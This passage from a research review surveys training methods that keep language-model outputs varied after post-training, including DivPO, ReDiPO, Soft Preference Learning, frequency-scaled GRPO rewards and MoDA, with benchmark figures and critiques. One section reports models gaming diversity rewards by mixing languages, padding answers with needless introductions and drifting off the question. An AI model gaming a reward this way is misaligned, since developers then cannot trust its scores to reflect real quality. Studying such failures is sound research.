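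A higher embedding score is useful only if it improves results on the task itself. The maths students and the simulated donations provide some evidence that it can, and human raters also noticed the difference. The metaphor experiment is less encouraging, because the embedding scores rose much more clearly than the number of ideas. For red-teaming, the question is still open. The safety test measured how often models refused harmful requests, but it didn't measure whether a generator using verbalized sampling finds more kinds of failure.

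## Can training be changed so that variety survives?

Changes to training can preserve or restore much of the variety that post-training removes, often with only a small loss of quality. Developers can change the examples a model learns from, the objective of preference training, or the reward in reinforcement learning. Most tests of these changes so far involve creative writing, short open-ended questions, or problems with a countable set of answers.

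### Tagging the subject of each answer

An SFT example teaches a model both how to answer and what to write about. Training on a well-written story about a girl in a cottage improves the model's stories, but it also makes the model more likely to write about girls and cottages. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*.

The method starts with pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. Another language model tags each passage with details such as its topic, location and characters, and the new model learns to write the tags and then the passage. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example contains a prompt, tags and an answer, but only errors in the answer count towards the training loss. The model therefore learns to write well about a given subject without direct training on which subjects to choose.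 When a user asks for a story, the model first writes its own tags, such as a location of Baghdad, and then a story that matches them.

The researchers trained models of three sizes and had them write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judging model labelled eight features of each story, including its location, genre and structure. The table shows the average entropy of those labels.

| Training | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
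|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| SFT with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Share of the loss avoided | 73% | 56% | 85% |

The paper's headline figure of 85% applies only to the largest model. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, average accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of ordinary SFT at every size.

The main drawback is that the method starts with pretraining, so a developer can't simply apply it to an existing model. With tags added only during SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, achieving less than half of the full method's gain.

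Their last experiment comes close to the direct test of SFT data proposed earlier. They fine-tuned copies of the largest model on about 200,000 short stories, limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, copies trained on fewer topics also wrote about fewer topics. With tags, the range of topics they wrote about depended much less on the data. This is good evidence that narrow SFT data can cause narrow output, at least when the model writes the same type of story it was trained on.

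### Choosing different preference pairs

DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, so a developer can change what the model learns by changing the pairs. Developers commonly sample many answers to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduce DivPO, which instead pairs the rarest answer from those near the top of the reward range with the most common answer from those near the bottom.

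Suppose a model's metaphors for time include a good river (scoring 0.80), a good glacier (0.78), a dull river (0.40) and a muddled candle (0.38). Under the usual rule, the model would be trained to prefer the good river to the candle, which makes rivers more likely. Training with DivPO would instead favor the glacier over the dull river, rewarding both quality and rarity. Widening the score ranges from which DivPO picks the preferred and rejected responses gives more weight to rarity.

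Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model 10,000 times for a random person's first name, birthplace and job, then calculated the share of valid answers that were distinct. The average across the three attributes was 24.1% before training, 8.5% after DPO and 54.1% after DivPO, while quality scores hardly changed. Both methods used fresh samples throughout training. The average for GPT-4o was 1.2%.

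The paper describes DivPO's output as 45.6% more diverse than DPO's, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. DivPO produced more than six times as many distinct values as DPO. The comparison also overstates the untrained model's diversity, because fewer than half of its answers were valid and repeats are less common in a smaller set.

On a second task, listing five keywords for a story, DivPO's lists had 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower on quality. When the original Llama model expanded the keywords into full paragraphs, the stories from DivPO's keywords had only 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's.

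DivPO chooses among answers that the post-trained model still gives, so it can't restore answers that have almost disappeared. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, get those answers from the base model. Their method, ReDiPO, has five steps:

1. Sample 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the assistant.
2. Have the assistant rewrite the base model's answers in its own style while keeping their content.
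3. Discard unsafe answers and those with a reward well below the assistant's average.
4. Score each remaining answer by its distance in meaning from the most similar other answer.
5. Pair answers with similar rewards, mark the more distinctive one as preferred, and run ordinary DPO on the pairs with the largest differences in distinctiveness.

Samuel and colleagues trained three models on about 5,500 open-ended prompts and tested them on NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's answers to a prompt are meaningfully different. The table shows the average number of distinct answers out of ten.

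| Model | Base | Assistant | After DPO | After DivPO | After ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

ReDiPO closed between 55% and 72% of the gap in variety between the assistant and the base model. When asked ten times to invent a monster for a game set underground, the Qwen assistant described a translucent child spirit every time. After ReDiPO, it invented ten different kinds of monster, including a stone-bodied spider.

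The loss of quality varied by model. Llama's score for following precise instructions fell from 74% to 68%, and Qwen's score for conversation fell from 7.5 to 7.0 out of 10, while Olmo's scores held steady. None of the three complied with harmful requests more often. In a separate comparison on Qwen, a method called DDPO, which gives more weight to pairs whose preferred answer is unusual, produced more distinct answers than ReDiPO (6.8 against 5.9). But the DDPO model complied with 30% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for ReDiPO.

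Most of ReDiPO's gain came from preferring the more distinctive answer. Olmo scored 7.4 with the full method but only 5.8 with random pairs. Matching the rewards mattered less, since removing that condition lowered the score only to 7.2.

DivPO did not raise diversity here, which conflicts with its original results. *Forty Shades of Blue* also retested it, on Qwen3 8B, and found that the average distance between answers rose from 0.16 to 0.27. The studies used different prompts and built their preference pairs differently, so DivPO's benefit seems to depend heavily on how developers apply it.

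### Controlling entropy separately

The KL penalty does two things at once. It rewards a model for spreading its probability over many answers, and it keeps the model close to the reference model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each effect its own weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − α Σ π(y) ln π(y) + β Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y)

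The second term is the entropy of the model's answers, and the third is higher when the reference model also finds those answers likely. If α and β are equal, this is the ordinary objective with a KL penalty. In general, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

A larger α therefore reduces the effect of reward differences, and a smaller β/α reduces the influence of the reference model's habits.

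Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives both equally often. A standard reward model converts this 4-to-1 preference into a reward gap of ln 4, which makes the optimal odds of A over B 4^(1/α) to 1. Under ordinary DPO with a β of 0.1, the odds are 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one. With an α of 1, they are 4 to 1, the same as among the raters.

Intermediate values of α can still leave little variety. Doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2, the paper's example setting, still gives odds of 1,024 to 1. Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked best between ordinary DPO and an α of 1, because quality fell at high values. Matching the raters exactly can also preserve their mistakes. In the preference data used for the chat tests, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably noise.

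At the optimum, Soft Preference Learning has the same effect as raising the temperature of a DPO model over whole answers instead of single tokens. The best answer stays the most likely, and the model is less prone to the stray words that spoil text at high temperatures. Chat tests with Mistral 7B paired three measures of quality with three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine combinations, and beat every sampling method tested, including min-p, in six.

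In mathematics, the method helped only on hard problems, and only when the model made many attempts. With 128 attempts at each of the hardest grade-school problems, it solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature. DPO did better on easy and medium problems, where its most likely answer is usually right.

Developers can also reverse the direction of the KL penalty, so that it heavily penalizes the model for dropping answers that the reference model gives. Lanchantin and colleagues report that Wang and others compared several such penalties in 2023 and found that the usual direction gave the best accuracy and the least diversity, while the reverse gave the most diversity but lower accuracy.

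### Dividing the reward by frequency

In GRPO, common successes get more total reinforcement than rare ones because they appear more often. Sinha and colleagues cancel this advantage with inverse probability scaling, which acts as a bonus for rarity:

adjusted reward = reward / share of attempts in the group with the same outcome

Suppose a river metaphor gets a reward of 0.8 and a thief metaphor 0.7, and a model uses the river in nine of ten attempts and the thief in the other. Dividing each reward by the metaphor's share of attempts gives 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, for the river and 0.7/0.1, or 7, for the thief. Training therefore makes the thief more common until the adjusted rewards are equal, at 1.5 each. The river's share is then 53% and the thief's is 47%, in proportion to their original rewards.

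The table compares the river metaphor's share at each objective's optimum. In the first case, the reference model uses the metaphors equally often, but the river scores higher. In the second, they score the same, but the reference model uses the river 90% of the time.

| Objective | River scores 0.8, thief 0.7 | Equal scores, river starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 100% | Any share |
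| KL penalty, β = 0.02 | 99.3% | 90% |
| Separate entropy term, α = 0.1, β = 0.02 | 73% | 61% |
| Reward divided by frequency, no KL penalty | 53% | 50% |

Dividing reward by frequency can preserve poor answers as well as good ones. Suppose two good answers earn 1 point each and a hundred poor ones earn 0.05 each. Together the poor answers account for 5 of the 7 available points, so at the optimum the model gives a poor answer 71% of the time. The method is safest when unacceptable answers earn nothing.

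The main language-model test met that condition. Sinha and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to propose explanations that fit the given evidence, with a reward of 1 for a valid explanation and 0 otherwise. They knew every valid explanation in advance, so they could measure what share the model found.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Diagrams of cause and effect | 16.0% | 43.9% |
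| Three-dimensional block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but the measure counts distinct valid explanations, so it doesn't show whether a single attempt became less accurate. The first task's 43.9% was also the best result from 15 combinations of group size and bonus limit, and the others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%. Small groups give poor estimates of frequency, and an outcome that appears in none of the attempts gets no bonus.

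In a drug design test, a small chemistry model trained this way found 7,371 high-scoring molecules in 10,000 evaluations, compared with 5,695 for an established method.

### Training numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* describes MoDA, a method that teaches a model to give varied answers only when asked. During training, six copies of each prompt carry different instructions, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Each answer earns one reward for quality and another for its distance in meaning from the closest of the other five answers. GRPO then uses these rewards to update the model, which can learn to take a different approach in each role. A user who wants one good answer leaves out the role.

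An answer earns the diversity reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on the scores of five answers the original model gave to the same prompt. Separate penalties discourage long answers, answers in the wrong language, and mentions of the role itself.

The table shows results for Qwen3 8B without written reasoning. Distance is the average across two creative-writing tests and two tests of scientific ideas. Accuracy is the average across seven general tests, on which MoDA used no roles. DARLING, another reinforcement learning method, multiplies a quality score by a diversity score.

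| Training | Mean distance | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.164 | 62.9% |
| DARLING | 0.312 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 73.2% |

Most of MoDA's gain in accuracy came from two tests on which the original model did far better when allowed to reason first. With reasoning turned on, MoDA's advantage in general accuracy was only one percentage point.

The quality of the varied answers rose on NoveltyBench but fell slightly on both tests of scientific ideas. On one of these, where the task is to come up with a future research paper, distance barely increased.

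With the same role instructions, MoDA's mean distance was 77% higher than the original model's, so the training itself increased variety.

### Can a model game a diversity reward?

A model can earn a diversity reward through differences that users don't care about, and *Forty Shades of Blue* reports several examples. Without the language penalty, some models mixed languages, which lowered quality. A version rewarded only for diversity had the highest diversity scores, but its accuracy collapsed when it answered in roles. Even with all the safeguards, GLM-4 9B learned to add needless introductions because the reward model scored long answers higher. Removing the introductions raised its quality score by 20%.

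MoDA's most extreme result may have a similar explanation. With reasoning turned on, the mean distance between answers to the same everyday prompt reached 0.91. In the Artificial Hivemind measurements, random answers to different prompts were 0.8 to 0.9 apart. The two studies used different embedding models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but such a high distance suggests that some answers may have strayed from the question. On NoveltyBench, the same model's quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.4. For the everyday prompts, the paper reports general accuracy instead of a quality score.

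The effect of a frequency bonus depends on how developers define an outcome. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts use a river metaphor, each worded differently, and one uses a thief metaphor. If every distinct text counts as its own outcome, all 16 have the same frequency and the thief metaphor gets no advantage. If a classifier groups the metaphors by idea, the thief metaphor's reward is multiplied by 16 and each river metaphor's by only 1.07. Even then, the bonus protects only the differences that the developer counts. In one of Sinha and colleagues' grid experiments, the model kept reaching both rewarded destinations but used only a few of the possible routes to each.

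Other measures have similar gaps. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-trained models' stories still contradicted each other more than they agreed, even though their meanings had become much more alike. A reward based on contradictions could therefore miss the narrowing. DivPO uses rarity, which can favour unusual words. For a story called "The Eyes of the World", DivPO produced 58 different keywords, including "perspicacious" and "ennui", while DPO produced 31. Those words make the keyword lists more varied but may not lead to different plots.

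*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, found that story openings and emotional arcs (how the mood changes over a story) became less varied even in a model trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that preference training contains hidden signals in favour of certain patterns, which the model learns to exploit.

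Despite this finding, the gains in subjects, names and settings are real differences between stories. But stories set in twenty cities can still follow one emotional arc, and a measure of average distance might not reveal it. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) similarly criticizes word counts and embedding distances for not specifying which features of a story are worth preserving. The tagging method might help, because developers choose what the tags describe and could add tags for the opening and the emotional arc, though Springer and colleagues did not test this.

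### How close are the tests to the three uses?

The main tests of the six methods did not cover writing red-teaming attacks, training a student model on the more varied output, or reproducing survey results. Samuel and colleagues used harmful requests only to check that their models still refused them. The novelty rewards described earlier have more direct evidence for red-teaming, because researchers tested them on attack generators. Dividing rewards by frequency could also suit red-teaming, since a tester can give unsuccessful attacks no reward, but it would need a reliable way to sort attacks by the weakness they exploit.

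DivPO's test with invented people most closely resembles synthetic data generation. A developer could use those people as personas in prompts, but Lanchantin and colleagues did not train a student model to test whether the personas helped. A more even mix of jobs and birthplaces might also not suit a simulated survey, because real populations contain many more shop assistants than astronauts.

In theory, Soft Preference Learning is the most relevant method for surveys, because it can reproduce the proportions of raters who prefer each answer. Slocum and colleagues found that a model's confidence matched its accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions better after Soft Preference Learning than after DPO. This result does not show whether the model's answers match the share of people who hold each opinion.

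Frequency scaling might also fix the problem in Ziaei's survey training, where rewarding answers by their popularity favoured the majority answer. If people split 60/40, dividing each reward by the answer's frequency would move the optimum to 60/40. Researchers could test this on the same survey data and compare it with fine-tuning directly on people's responses.
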